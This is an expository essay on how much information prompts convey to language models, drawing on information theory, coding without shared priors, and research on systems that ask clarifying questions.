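*Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again* tested how much text a language model can reproduce from one extra vector at the start of its input. The model was left unchanged, and only the numbers in the vector were adjusted, separately for each text. A text counted as reproduced if the model predicted at least 99 percent of its tokens correctly, given the correct earlier tokens at each step. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B reproduced texts of up to 1,568 tokens. With random words, where knowledge of English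 is little help, it reproduced up to 792.

The limit depended on how unpredictable the text was rather than on its length. By the paper's measure, a single vector reduced Llama-3.1-8B's uncertainty about the text by more than 4,500 bits, and the reduction was similar for old novels, recent fan fiction and random words. Predictable text used less of this capacity per token. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 of them.

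The models used only part of the available capacity. A vector of 2,048 16-bit numbers holds 32,768 bits, enough in theory to encode 1,931 tokens from a vocabulary of 128,256. With a vector of this size, Llama-3.2-1B correctly predicted about 426 more tokens than without one, or 22 percent of the theoretical maximum.

No user can type such a vector. A typed token selects one of the 128,256 vectors on the model's fixed list, so it conveys at most 17 bits. The experiment found its vectors with an optimization procedure that already had the text. Reproducing a text is also easier than acting on it properly. Peng's results with JSON, for instance, show that a model can receive every detail of a request and still respond poorly.

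But the experiment makes it unlikely that a model's input capacity is too small for a typed request. If the information Kuratov and colleagues found in one vector were the only limit on $B$, the theorem would give a positive floor only if there were more than $2^{4{,}500}$ equally likely tasks. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. When a model misreads a request, the cause is more likely to be how it uses the prompt than how much of the prompt it can hold.

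### When explaining is not worth the effort

Castro, Gao and Martin (2023), in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*, explain why users may choose to give an AI system little information. Users in their model know exactly what they want and could describe it as precisely as they like, but describing it takes effort. Each user either accepts the system's default output, explains enough to get something closer, or does the work alone.

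The model reduces what a user wants to one number $\theta$, such as the preferred length of a text or its political slant. Across the population, $\theta$ follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the system knows this curve. The user sends a signal $s$ that equals $\theta$ plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma_U$, and chooses how large the noise will be. The system then produces the best estimate of $\theta$, a weighted average of the signal and the population mean:

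$$\hat\theta=\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_U^2}\,s+\frac{\sigma_U^2}{\sigma^2+\sigma_U^2}\,\mu.$$

A vague signal leaves the output near the mean, and a precise one brings it close to what the user wants. Precision has a price, which Castro and colleagues set in proportion to mutual information. The user minimizes

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat\theta-\theta)^2\big]+\lambda I,\qquad I=\tfrac12\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma_U^2}\right),$$

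where $\lambda$ is the cost of conveying one nat. A perfectly precise signal would carry infinite information and therefore cost too much for anyone.

Suppose users want reports of 10 pages on average, with a standard deviation of 2 pages, and that conveying one nat (about 1.44 bits) is as unpleasant as getting a report 2 pages too long or too short. The 61 percent of users who want between 8.3 and 11.7 pages then say nothing about length and accept 10. Someone who wants 12 pages conveys half a bit and gets 11 pages on average, while someone who wants 14 conveys 1.1 bits and gets about 13.

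The largest errors fall on users whose wishes are almost, but not quite, unusual enough for them to explain, such as a user who wants 11.7 pages and gets 10. Users with the most unusual wishes have a reason to explain them. If users can also write the report themselves, and find this as unpleasant as getting a report that is 2 pages off, then the roughly 15 percent who want fewer than 7.1 or more than 12.9 pages stop using the system.

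When everyone uses the system, outputs always vary less than preferences do, and the gap widens as explaining takes more effort. In the page example, the variance in report length is just over half the variance in the length people wanted. The average user conveys only about 0.3 bits about length, although the channel could carry fifty times as much. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, outputs come to vary as much as preferences. So when $B$ is low because explaining takes effort, a better interface can raise it without any change in the language.

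Castro and colleagues also consider what happens if developers train each new system on the outputs of the last one. The training data then varies less, so the same signal moves the output less and fewer people find it worth sending. If everyone keeps using the system and preferences lie within a limited range, all outputs eventually become identical. If the range is unlimited but the variance is finite, this cannot happen in a finite number of rounds, because some people's preferences are always unusual enough to be worth explaining. People who do the work themselves also keep some variety in the training data.

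The weakest part of the model is its assumption that every extra degree of precision takes more effort. Typing "14 pages" takes about a second and specifies the length exactly. The assumption is more plausible for tone or style, where getting closer to what one wants may take several drafts and corrections. The signal in the model represents the whole exchange, including edits, so its 0.3 bits are not an estimate for a first prompt. The model also assumes that users know the system's default and can predict how far it will be from what they want, so it leaves out errors that users make because they lack this knowledge.

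Castro and colleagues support their mathematical proofs with simulations and cite other research for evidence from real users. In one experiment they cite, by Doshi and Hauser (2024), help from generative AI made short stories more creative but also more similar to one another. Castro and colleagues' model predicts this similarity, but it could also arise because AI systems suggest similar ideas to everyone, however much each writer explains. A researcher could distinguish these causes by making it easier for writers to explain what they want, leaving the AI system unchanged, and checking whether the stories become more varied.

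### One prompt, sent once

Although a prompt has so much room, the noisy-channel coding theorem does not guarantee reliable communication for a worker who types one line. The theorem requires many uses of the channel, a shared code and noise with known statistics, and the worker has none of these.

One could treat each token as a separate use of the channel and a long prompt as a block. This works to some extent for typing errors, because the rest of a sentence usually reveals a wrong letter, but much less well for misunderstandings. If the model takes "the last quarter" to mean the most recent one rather than the fourth, it will probably misread the rest of the prompt in the same way, so the errors do not average out. A user can reduce the risk by adding detail, such as "the fourth quarter, October to December", but no theorem establishes how much detail is enough.

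The impossibility results hold for a single message, so the theorem of Mguni and colleagues applies even to one prompt.

For a single prompt we can also calculate exactly how well the best possible receiver would do. When prompt $y$ arrives, the receiver can name only one intent, and should name the most probable one. The chance of being right is therefore

$$P(\text{right})=\sum_y \max_x\, p(x)\,p(y\mid x),$$

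where $p(x)$ is the prior probability of intent $x$ and $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that someone with this intent writes $y$. With eight equally likely reports and only the prompts "sales" and "staffing", each of the two terms is $1/8$ and the sum is 25 percent. For the speech recognizer, which also conveys one bit, the eight terms of $0.63/8$ add up to 63 percent.

A single prompt is enough if no two intents ever lead to the same prompt and the receiver knows which prompts go with which intents, because the sum in the formula is then 1. This requires neither long blocks nor a designer. With $K$ equally likely intents and $M$ possible prompts, the chance of being right is at most $M/K$, but so many texts are possible that this limit doesn't matter for typed requests.

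Sending one message at a time also adds little length if the line has no noise and both sides share a code. The code can give each intent of probability $p$ a string of $\log_2(1/p)$ binary digits, rounded up. Rounding adds less than one digit, so the average length is less than one digit above the entropy. If half of all requests are for the fourth-quarter sales report and the other seven reports share the rest equally, the entropy is 2.4 bits. A code with one digit for the common report and four for each of the others averages 2.5.

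The lack of a code is therefore a more serious obstacle than the single use, because without a code the system has to rely on how other people have used the worker's words.

### How a researcher could estimate B

Neither the theorem of Mguni and colleagues nor the experiments of Peng and of Kunievsky and Evans estimate $B$ for real users.

A direct experiment would start with a large set of intents, say 1,024, and assign one at random to each of many participants. The researcher could show each participant a finished chart or report, rather than a written description they could copy, and ask them to write a prompt that would produce it. A receiver (a language model or a person) would then read each prompt and try to pick the intended item out of the 1,024.

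The error rate gives a lower limit on the information. Rearranging Fano's inequality, with $e$ for the error rate, gives

$$I\ \ge\ (1-e)\log_2 K-1,$$

so a receiver that is right 90 percent of the time shows that the prompts carried at least 8 of the 10 bits. To show that there is a floor under error, however, a researcher needs an upper limit on the information, which is much harder to find. If the receiver is right only 40 percent of the time, the prompts may lack the missing information, or this receiver may have failed to use it. Trying several models and human readers would help, but a better reader might always turn up. The firmest evidence would be word-for-word identical prompts from participants with different intents, because no receiver that has only the prompt can tell those apart.

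The experiment would be most useful if it varied the possible causes of a low $B$ one at a time. Paying participants for each correct identification would show how much of the loss comes from lack of effort. Showing them the other 1,023 items before they write would show how much comes from not knowing which details matter. Giving the same prompts to different receivers would show how much depends on the receiver. If many bits were still missing when participants were paid for accuracy, had seen all the alternatives and had the best available receivers, that would be good evidence for a limit in language itself.

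One drawback of assigned intents is that people may take less care over a chart they were told to want than over a report their own board will read. Studying real requests would avoid this, but the researcher would not know the true intent or how probable it was. Asking users to show their intent by choosing from finished outputs might change what they want.

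## What sender and receiver already share

The counts of bits in a request were based on the assumption that the user and the system had the same list of possible requests and gave them the same probabilities. This is seldom true of users and language models. How much a prompt conveys therefore depends on the system that receives it. A few words are enough if the system already has some of the information about what the user wants, but not if its prior is badly wrong.

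### What the receiver already knows

Side information is anything the receiver knows about the message apart from the signal. Suppose the office worker wants one of eight equally likely reports, and the system can tell from the worker's calendar that it must be about the third quarter. That leaves two reports, which differ only in topic, so the worker needs to convey one bit instead of three. With side information $Z$, the average number of bits needed falls from $H(X)$ to $H(X\mid Z)$.

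The sender does not always have to know what the receiver knows. If the reports are numbered from 1 to 8 and the system has narrowed the choice to two equally likely neighbors, such as 4 and 5, the worker can identify the right one without knowing which two remain. One bit is enough, saying whether the report's number is odd or even. Slepian and Wolf proved in 1973 that, more generally, a sender who encodes long blocks of messages needs only about $H(X\mid Z)$ bits per message, even without access to $Z$.

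Both sides still have to know how the side information relates to the messages, and they need a code that uses it. A worker who didn't know the system had narrowed the list to two neighbors would have no reason to type "odd".

### The cost of a wrong prior

Suppose someone designs an efficient code for a prior $Q$, so that message $x$ gets about $\log_2(1/Q(x))$ binary digits, but the messages actually occur with probabilities $P$. The average length, ignoring rounding, is

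$$\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{Q(x)}=\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{1}{P(x)}+\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=H(P)+D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

The extra cost is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Mguni and colleagues used to measure error.

For example, suppose a user wants a table half the time and ordinary prose the other half. If the model's prior matches those frequencies, either request takes 1 bit. If the model instead gives tables a probability of 1/64, asking for a table takes 6 bits and asking for prose takes about 0.02 bits. The average is then about 3 bits, of which 1 is entropy and 2 come from the mismatched prior.

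People write prompts in ordinary language rather than code strings, and a wrong prior also weakens the hints they give. Suppose the user adds "so that I can compare the figures", and people who want a table are 99 times as likely to write this as people who want prose. A reader who started from even odds should now be 99 percent sure that the user wants a table. A reader who started from a probability of 1/64 should be only 61 percent sure. If the prior gives tables a probability of zero, no hint can raise it.

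### Writing for a reader whose prior is unknown

The formula assumes that the sender uses a code designed for the receiver's prior, but a user does not know what probabilities a language model assigns. Juba, Kalai and colleagues (2011), in *Compression without a common prior*, study a sender who knows only that the two priors are similar. They call the sender's prior $p$ and the receiver's prior $q$ "α-close" if, for every message $m$,

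$$\tfrac1\alpha\,p(m)\ \le\ q(m)\ \le\ \alpha\,p(m).$$

Ordinary efficient codes can fail badly when the sender and receiver have different priors. If their priors were identical, the sender could say "three" to mean the third most likely message. But if they ranked the messages even slightly differently, the receiver might get every message wrong.

Juba and colleagues avoid this with a shared dictionary, which lists the messages each expression could mean. The receiver chooses the most probable of these. The sender uses the shortest expression for which the intended message is more than $\alpha^2$ times as probable, under $p$, as any other message the expression could mean. The margin must be $\alpha^2$ because the receiver may underestimate the probability of the intended message by a factor of $\alpha$ and overestimate that of another message by the same factor.

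Suppose "the report" could mean the sales report or the staffing report. The worker gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.05, a ratio of 12. If $\alpha$ is 3, the required margin is 9, so "the report" is clear enough. If $\alpha$ is 4, the margin is 16, and the worker has to write "the sales report".

The main theorem concerns a dictionary that assigns expressions to messages at random. If both sides have this dictionary and the sender knows $\alpha$, the receiver recovers every message correctly for any pair of α-close priors, and the average length is at most

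$$H(p)+2\log_2\alpha+2\ \text{bits}.$$

In the example of the table, $\alpha$ is 32, so this guarantee costs up to 12 bits more than the entropy.

Braverman and Juba (2018), in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding*, proved that a code that never fails needs at least about $2\log_2\alpha$ extra bits. A simplified version of their argument shows why. Suppose there are $2^{20}$ possible reports, about a million. The worker knows which one they want, and the system has narrowed the choice to 1,024 equally likely ones, but the worker does not know which 1,024. The divergence formula gives 10 bits. However, if any two reports had the same label, both might be on the system's shortlist, so a code that never fails needs a different label for every report. That takes 20 bits, as many as if the system had not narrowed the choice at all.

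Accepting occasional failures makes the code shorter. If both sides know a random 15-digit binary label for each report, the chance that another report on the shortlist has the same label is at most about 3 percent. In general, Braverman and Juba show that allowing a failure rate of $\varepsilon$ reduces the number of extra bits to about $\log_2\alpha+\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$, and that this is also close to the best possible.

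### Why ambiguity can be useful

Juba and colleagues argue that their model partly explains why natural languages are so ambiguous. Suppose each expression had only one meaning, the same in every context. A million messages would then need a million different expressions, averaging at least about 19 binary digits. Some messages would need expressions this long even when everyone knew what the speaker was about to say. If expressions can have several meanings, a short one is enough whenever the context makes the intended meaning much more likely than the others.

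This is a good reply to the linguist Noam Chomsky, whom they quote as calling language "poorly designed for communicative efficiency". The proof shows that ambiguity makes short messages possible, but it can't show that languages became ambiguous for this reason. The receiver takes the most probable reading that the dictionary allows. This rule also captures part of what Sperber and Wilson meant by inference, although the dictionary fixes the possible readings in advance.

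Haramaty and Sudan call the shared dictionary a major assumption in *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (2012), which looks for codes without shared randomness. The known codes that do without the dictionary are much longer. Users and language models share ordinary English, but they may disagree about what an expression can mean as well as how likely each meaning is. Juba and colleagues also acknowledge that their model treats all misreadings as equally bad. In a letter of recommendation, "you would be lucky to get him to work for you" can mean that he is an excellent hire or that he is lazy, and confusing the two is a serious error.

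### A partner whose language is unknown

A user can sometimes succeed without a shared dictionary by trying different approaches and watching the results. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented Communication* (Goldreich, Juba and Sudan, 2011) analyzes a user who wants something done and a server that could do it but may use an unfamiliar language. Its everyday example is a computer connected to a printer whose file format it does not know. A third party, the referee, represents the goal by determining whether the exchange has succeeded. A server counts as helpful if at least one user strategy would achieve the goal with it.

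The user needs a way to sense success, meaning a test based on what the user can observe. The test is safe if it keeps giving negative results whenever the user keeps failing. It is viable with a particular server if the negative results eventually stop when the user follows a suitable strategy.

The main theorem covers goals such as printing an endless series of pages, where the user succeeds if the errors stop at some point. It has two conditions:

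- A program can list all the strategies under consideration.
- For every server in a given class, the list contains a strategy with a test that is viable with that server and safe with all servers in the class.

A single strategy then achieves the goal with every server in the class. It tries the listed strategies in turn, gives each one time to recover from earlier mistakes, and moves on when the test is negative. It also returns to strategies it has already tried, because the test can be wrongly negative.

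Suppose a user has one of two printers but doesn't know which. One prints each binary digit unchanged, and the other swaps 0 and 1. Without feedback, no strategy works with both. If the user can test whether the last digit came out right, they can start with one convention and switch after an error.

Goldreich and colleagues show that sensing is unavoidable when the user has to achieve a goal once and then stop. Any strategy that works with every server must include a rule for when to stop, and that rule tests whether the user has achieved the goal.

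This condition often fails when people use language models. A worker who receives the wrong quarter's report can see the mistake and reword the request. But someone who asks for a summary of a contract they have not read may be unable to tell a faithful summary from a misleading one, so trying several prompts may not bring them closer to what they want.

Trial and error can also take far too long. Suppose a server responds only to messages that begin with a secret password. Whatever strategy the user follows, some password of 43 binary digits will cause at least a million errors. In Juba and Sudan (2010), *Efficient Semantic Communication via Compatible Beliefs*, the answer to this problem is that helpful servers are not usually built to keep people out. The paper describes a server by a probability distribution over the ways of communicating that its designers meant it to handle, and a user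 by a distribution over the ways that the user thinks a typical server will handle. The overlap between them is

$$\sum_u \min\{P(u),Q(u)\}.$$

Under the theorem, the time needed to get a yes-or-no problem solved grows at most polynomially as the overlap shrinks, provided that the user can sample from their own distribution and the server works efficiently for its intended users. Language models are closer to this case than to the password case, since developers train them on wordings people commonly use.

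### Agents with unequal memory

Sender and receiver may also differ in which situations they can tell apart. Nixon (2026), in *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication*, considers two agents, which could be people or programs, that observe the same events but have different amounts of memory. An agent with little memory groups many histories of events into a single class because it can't tell them apart, while an agent with more memory divides the same histories into smaller classes. The paper uses "intent" to mean the sender's estimate of the state of its surroundings, its choice of action and the value it predicts, rather than what a user wants.

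The main theorem gives a condition under which some error is unavoidable. If the sender can transmit $R$ bits per step, it has $2^R$ possible messages. Suppose one of the receiver's classes occurs regularly and contains more than $2^R$ of the sender's classes. Two of these must then share a message, so the receiver can't tell them apart. If all classes are equally common, the threshold is

$$\log_2|\mathcal Q_A|-\log_2|\mathcal Q_B|,$$

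where $|\mathcal Q_A|$ and $|\mathcal Q_B|$ are the numbers of classes for the sender and the receiver.

Nixon also proves that error can shrink exponentially with the length of the exchange when the rate exceeds $H(\mathcal Q_A\mid\mathcal Q_B)$, the information the sender must add to what the receiver already knows. The result requires that the classes at different steps be independent, that the receiver's actions not affect what the sender observes, and that the sender's intent be the same throughout each of the sender's classes.

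The experiments used small simulated environments. In one with five states, the sender could distinguish 781 classes and the receiver 289, which gives a threshold of 1.43 bits per step. The error fell sharply near this rate. In RockSample, a standard test problem about a rover that looks for valuable rocks, the error stayed above 0.73 at rates below the threshold of 3 bits per step and fell to 0.52 above it. Increasing the receiver's memory from one state helped more, lowering the minimum error to 0.17 with two states and 0.11 with three.

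In a stricter test in the five-state environment, however, the codes seem to have gained nothing from what the receiver already knew. For very small errors, they needed 5, 8, 10 and 12 bits when histories had up to 2, 3, 4 and 5 steps. With five possible observations per step, there are 31, 156, 781 and 3,906 such histories, and naming one of them outright takes exactly the same number of bits in each case. In principle, the receiver's knowledge could have saved many of those bits. When the agents acted purposefully rather than at random, identifying the sender's class took 2.39 bits per step without side information but only 0.08 with it.

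Nixon cautions that nobody can yet estimate the number of classes for real systems, so the theory predicts how the required communication grows with the difference between two agents but gives no figures for a language model and a person. Its main application is also the reverse of prompting, since a capable AI system is the sender and a human overseer is the receiver. If a model could distinguish everything its user can, the threshold for a prompt would be zero. A more common problem with prompts is that the user and the system have different evidence. The worker knows about the board meeting, for example, and the system does not. Nixon leaves open the case in which each agent observes something the other cannot.

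### Information relative to users and a reader

How much information a prompt carries about the user's intent depends on what the people who might send it want, how they write, and what the reader knows and can work out.

Suppose the worker types either "The same report as last time" or "The next one on the list", each half the time. Last time's report was equally likely to be any of the eight. Neither sentence tells a new assistant anything about which report the worker wants, because all eight remain equally likely. An assistant who remembers last time's report has two candidates before reading the prompt and one afterward, so either sentence conveys one bit.

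Mutual information also assumes a reader who draws every justified conclusion from the text. By this measure, an encrypted message reveals a lot about an opponent's plans even to someone who cannot decrypt it. Xu and colleagues therefore define a measure for readers with limited abilities in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of prediction methods the reader can use. The usable information in prompt $Y$ about intent $X$ is

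$$I_{\mathcal V}(Y\to X)=H_{\mathcal V}(X)-H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid Y).$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(X)$ is the lowest average of $\log_2(1/\text{probability given to the true intent})$ that any method in $\mathcal V$ can achieve without the prompt, and $H_{\mathcal V}(X\mid Y)$ is the lowest average with the prompt. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible method, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information.

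The data-processing inequality does not hold for usable information. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out, decrypting a text increases the information a reader can use. This may explain why models in Peng's study did better with ordinary headings than with JSON. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument about training data. The same data can look random to one observer and structured to another with more computing power, so computation can create information that a limited observer can learn.

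An individual prompt can even carry negative usable information. Suppose a worker is writing for the board, and the model assigns a 90 percent probability to the board being the audience. The worker then mentions that the bank has asked about the figures, and the probability falls to 30 percent. For this model, the remark conveyed $\log_2(0.3/0.9)\approx-1.6$ bits about the audience.

### Fixing the users and the model

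Someone who wants to measure prompts can reply that a quantity may be relative and still be perfectly definite. A researcher can choose a group of users and a particular model, hold both fixed, and measure how much the prompts convey. If $Q(x\mid y)$ is the probability the model gives to intent $x$ after reading prompt $y$, its average remaining uncertainty is

$$\mathbb E\!\left[\log_2\frac{1}{Q(X\mid Y)}\right]=H(X\mid Y)+\mathbb E_Y\big[D\big(P(\cdot\mid Y)\,\|\,Q(\cdot\mid Y)\big)\big].$$

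This is the mismatch formula again, applied after the model has read the prompt. The first term is the information missing from the prompts, and the second is the amount added by the model's wrong probabilities.

Suppose that 70 percent of the people who type "Write the sales report" want the fourth quarter, and 10 percent want each of the others. An ideal reader, who knows these percentages, still needs an average of 1.36 bits to identify the quarter. A model that gives each quarter a 25 percent chance needs 2 bits, and a model that gives 70 percent to the first quarter and 10 percent to each of the others needs 3.04 bits. In all three cases, 1.36 bits are missing from the prompt, and any additional bits are due to the model's inaccurate probabilities.

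The reply is sound, and this separation would help settle whether a failure comes from the prompt or the model. But it requires knowing how often users with different intents write the same words. Without that, a researcher can measure only the total. The result also applies only to the users and model studied. A figure for accountants might not hold for programmers, and a model update could change it even if everyone kept writing the same prompts.

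### When the system remembers the user

A system that remembers a user can replace its prior for people in general with one for that person. Suppose the worker writes for the board 99 times in 100 and splits the rest equally among the other seven audiences. If a system gives all eight audiences the same probability, the worker has to supply 3 bits each time to identify the audience. Once the system has learned the worker's habits, the average falls to 0.11 bits.

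Braverman and Juba note that the extra bits required by an uncertain prior are no longer needed in the long run if the source of the messages stays the same, because the receiver can estimate the probabilities from past messages. Juba and colleagues suggest that computers and printers could update their priors this way from the documents they exchange.

But people's habits change, and a prior that fits most requests better can fit the exceptions much worse. When this worker does write for the bank, the request takes 9.5 bits instead of 3. Stating "for the bank" explicitly will normally still be enough, but a hint that would have worked with a new system may not be.

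Memory can also make it harder for users to predict how a system will interpret their prompts. People can learn a system's defaults from one another if everyone gets the same ones, but if the defaults depend on stored conversations, a user who can't see what is stored may not know what "the usual report" will produce. Even if memory brings the system's prior closer to the user's, a user who doesn't know how close the two are must still write a longer prompt to be sure.

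## What questions and conversation add

A user who can't tell how a system will interpret a prompt can send a short one, read the result and correct any misunderstanding. The system can also ask a question before it starts work. Most of the limits described so far apply to a single prompt, so they may not hold once the user and the system exchange several messages.

### What feedback does for a channel

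In information theory, feedback means that the sender learns what the receiver got. Shannon proved in 1956 that feedback doesn't raise the capacity $C$ of a memoryless channel, in which each output depends only on the symbol just sent. This is because each use of the channel conveys at most $C$ bits, however the sender chooses the symbol, so $n$ uses convey at most $nC$ bits. Good codes already come close to this limit without feedback. *On zero-error communication via quantum channels in the presence of noiseless feedback* (2015) relies on Shannon's theorem in extending his work to quantum channels.

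Feedback can make the coding much simpler, however. Suppose a line loses one binary digit in four and the receiver can see which digits are missing. The line's capacity is then 0.75 bits per use. Without feedback, the sender needs long blocks and a carefully designed code to get close to that rate. With feedback, the sender can repeat each lost digit until it arrives. This takes 4/3 attempts per digit on average, or 0.75 digits per use.

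Feedback can also raise the maximum rate at which a sender can communicate without errors. Shannon found a formula for this rate with feedback, but *Zero-error feedback capacity via dynamic programming* (2009) notes that the general problem without feedback remains unsolved. The answer is known for a channel with five symbols in a ring, where each symbol can arrive as itself or as the next one. Its maximum error-free rate is 1.16 bits per use without feedback and 1.32 with it.

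According to *Algorithms for q-ary Error-Correcting Codes with Limited Magnitude and Feedback* (2020), a code with feedback is equivalent to the Rényi–Ulam game, in which one player identifies an object by asking questions and the other may lie a limited number of times.

### Why a correction can add so much

Shannon's theorem compares the best codes for a fixed number of uses, but every new message in a conversation is a further use of the channel. If $Y_1$ is the first prompt and $Y_2$ is the user's reply to the draft, the two together convey

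$$I(X;Y_1,Y_2)=I(X;Y_1)+I(X;Y_2\mid Y_1).$$

The office worker's prompt, "Write the sales report", conveys 1 bit. If the worker then names the right quarter whenever the draft has the wrong one, the reply conveys the missing 2 bits. If the worker says only whether the quarter was right, the reply conveys 0.81 bits on average.

The draft also shows the worker that the prompt should have named the quarter. The correction makes up for a poor first prompt rather than limited channel capacity, so it doesn't conflict with Shannon's theorem.

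An error floor calculated for one prompt therefore may not hold for a conversation. Mguni and colleagues' theorem still applies if $B$ includes the information from every turn, but $B$ can then grow with each reply.

### How much a question is worth

A system that asks a question wants an answer that will reduce its uncertainty as much as possible. The expected information gain of a question $q$ is the average reduction over the possible answers $a$:

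$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(X)-\sum_a p(a\mid q)\,H(X\mid a,q).$$

This is the mutual information between the intent and the answer. Suppose there are eight equally likely reports, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, and four are about sales. "Is it about sales?" gains 1 bit whether the answer is yes or no. "Is it the third-quarter sales report?" gains 3 bits if the answer is yes, which happens one time in eight, and 0.19 bits if the answer is no, because seven reports remain. Its average gain is 0.54 bits.

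Three questions that each halve the possibilities always identify the report, while asking about one report at a time takes 4.4 questions on average. An open question such as "Which quarter?" gains 2 bits, because it has four possible answers.

The best question depends on how likely each request is. If half of all requests are for the fourth-quarter sales report and the other seven reports share the rest equally, asking whether the user wants that report gains one bit, while asking whether the report is about sales gains 0.86 bits.

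An uncertain answer isn't enough to make a question useful. Written the other way around, the expected information gain is

$$\mathrm{EIG}(q)=H(A)-H(A\mid X),$$

where $A$ is the answer. Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, give the example of asking about someone's favorite ice cream to find out which films they like. The answer is hard to predict, but it remains just as hard to predict for someone who knows the person's taste in films, so the gain is zero.

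### Systems that choose their questions

*Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. A language model proposes several yes-or-no questions and, for each one, divides a list of possibilities into those that would make the answer yes and those that would make it no. It then simulates up to three rounds of questions and answers and asks the question with the highest expected score. The score is close to the expected information gain but favors even splits more strongly. Hu and colleagues tested the method on the game 20 Questions, medical diagnosis and technical troubleshooting.

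Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025), in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, choose questions by how the answers would divide the possible solutions to a user's request. They prove that, for a given number of possible answers, an even split is best if all solutions are equally likely and the user answers truthfully. In a game of guessing animals, their system generated 20 candidate animals and five questions at each step, then asked the question that split the animals most evenly. Over ten rounds, it ranked the right animal higher than did a model that simply asked questions or one that chose the best of five questions itself. The advantage was smaller for the more capable of the two main models.

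Kobalczyk and colleagues also applied the method to 48 programming tasks. Each question was a test case, such as what the program should return for a given input. After four questions, the models wrote correct programs more often than when they chose test cases without the method. However, the answers came from running a correct program, which a real user wouldn't have. Kobalczyk and colleagues also acknowledge that the answered test cases may have helped the models with tasks that were difficult rather than ambiguous.

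Choudhury and colleagues use the full formula, including the uncertainty that remains in the answer once the intent is known. Their model generates its own possibilities and discards any that contradict earlier answers. They tested six models on 300 targets in 20 Questions, and the success rate averaged 37.4 percentage points higher than when the models just asked whatever seemed informative. In another test, the system asked five multiple-choice questions about films and then recommended ten. A language model played each of 200 users and rated the recommendations. The method improved the ratings, although simple prompting did comparatively better here than in 20 Questions.

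More recent work trains models to ask better questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, reward a small model when a question and its answer make the user's true goal more probable:

$$R=\frac1L\big[\log P(g\mid x,q,a)-\log P(g\mid x)\big],$$

where $g$ is a written statement of the goal, $L$ is its length in tokens and $x$ is the conversation so far. Not asking earns a reward of zero. The trained model assists an agent that handles retail and airline customer service.

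The table compares success rates with and without these methods. In the tests by Hu and colleagues, the model had a complete list of possibilities.

| Work | Task | Alternative | Success of the alternative | Success of the method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 20 Questions, 111 common items, GPT-4 | Unaided questions | 50.5% | 71.2% |
| Hu and colleagues | Diagnosis, 15 types of disease, GPT-4 | Unaided questions | 72.3% | 88.0% |
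| Hu and colleagues | Troubleshooting, 153 faults, GPT-4 | Unaided questions | 43.7% | 67.3% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 20 Questions, animals, GPT-4o | Unaided questions | 45% | 93% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 20 Questions, celebrities, GPT-4o | Unaided questions | 45% | 86% |
| Choudhury and colleagues | 20 Questions, things, GPT-4o | Unaided questions | 34% | 64% |
| Deng and colleagues | Customer service | No questions | 15.4% | 17.8% |

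Much of the improvement in the guessing games comes from splitting the possibilities evenly. When Choudhury and colleagues had GPT-4o do only that, it identified 83 percent of the animals, 63 percent of the celebrities and 40 percent of the things. The gains in customer service are too small to be sure of. On the test's 50 airline tasks, the improvement of three percentage points amounts to one or two tasks.

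### Lists, probabilities and simulated answers

These systems work best when they are given a list of the possibilities. When GPT-4 had to list the possible faults itself, its success in troubleshooting fell from 67.3 to 43.5 percent, about the same as unaided questions achieved with the full list. In one of the diagnosis tests, which covered only five diseases, success fell from 97 to 49 percent. Listing everything "Make it shorter" could mean is much harder than listing animals.

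The models' own probabilities are unreliable too. Kobalczyk and colleagues found that weighting the animals by probabilities from GPT models worked much worse than treating all the animals as equally likely. Choudhury and colleagues report that models settle too early on a few possibilities and propose some that contradict earlier answers. When they used GPT-4o's guesses without filtering them, its success rate with animals fell from 93 to 25 percent.

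Treating all remaining possibilities as equally likely avoids some of these errors, but it also discards useful defaults. Suppose that four of the eight possible audiences are inside the company, and that nine reports in ten are for the board. A system that treats all eight as equally likely will ask whether the audience is inside the company, because it calculates that the answer will provide 1 bit. The answer will provide only 0.32 bits on average, while the answer to "Is it for the board?" would provide 0.47.

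In almost all of these experiments, a language model also plays the user. The simulated user in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) must answer only the point in question, in under 20 words, and push back if the question is vague. Deng and colleagues made their simulated user strict because a more helpful one would reveal the goal even when asked a generic question, so the model could earn rewards without learning to ask good questions. The measured value of a question therefore depends on how much the researchers let the simulated user volunteer. Real users may misunderstand a question, give a wrong answer or mention something important that the model didn't ask about.

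*CLAIM* (2026) simulates an answer to each candidate question and chooses the question after which several language models' responses have the lowest entropy. It cannot check those responses against the user's true intent when it selects a question. A question could therefore score well by leading all the models to the same mistake, as with the consistent wrong answers that Zhang and colleagues observed.

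### When asking costs more than it saves

Every question takes some of the user's time. Suppose again that nine reports in ten are for the board, that answering a question takes the worker a minute, and that a report for the wrong audience wastes 20 minutes. Writing for the board without asking wastes 2 minutes on average, so asking saves time. But if the worker would notice the mistake immediately and could correct it in a minute, writing first would waste only 0.1 minutes on average. When a correction takes no longer than an answer, it's usually better to write first, because the worker has to correct only the reports that are wrong.

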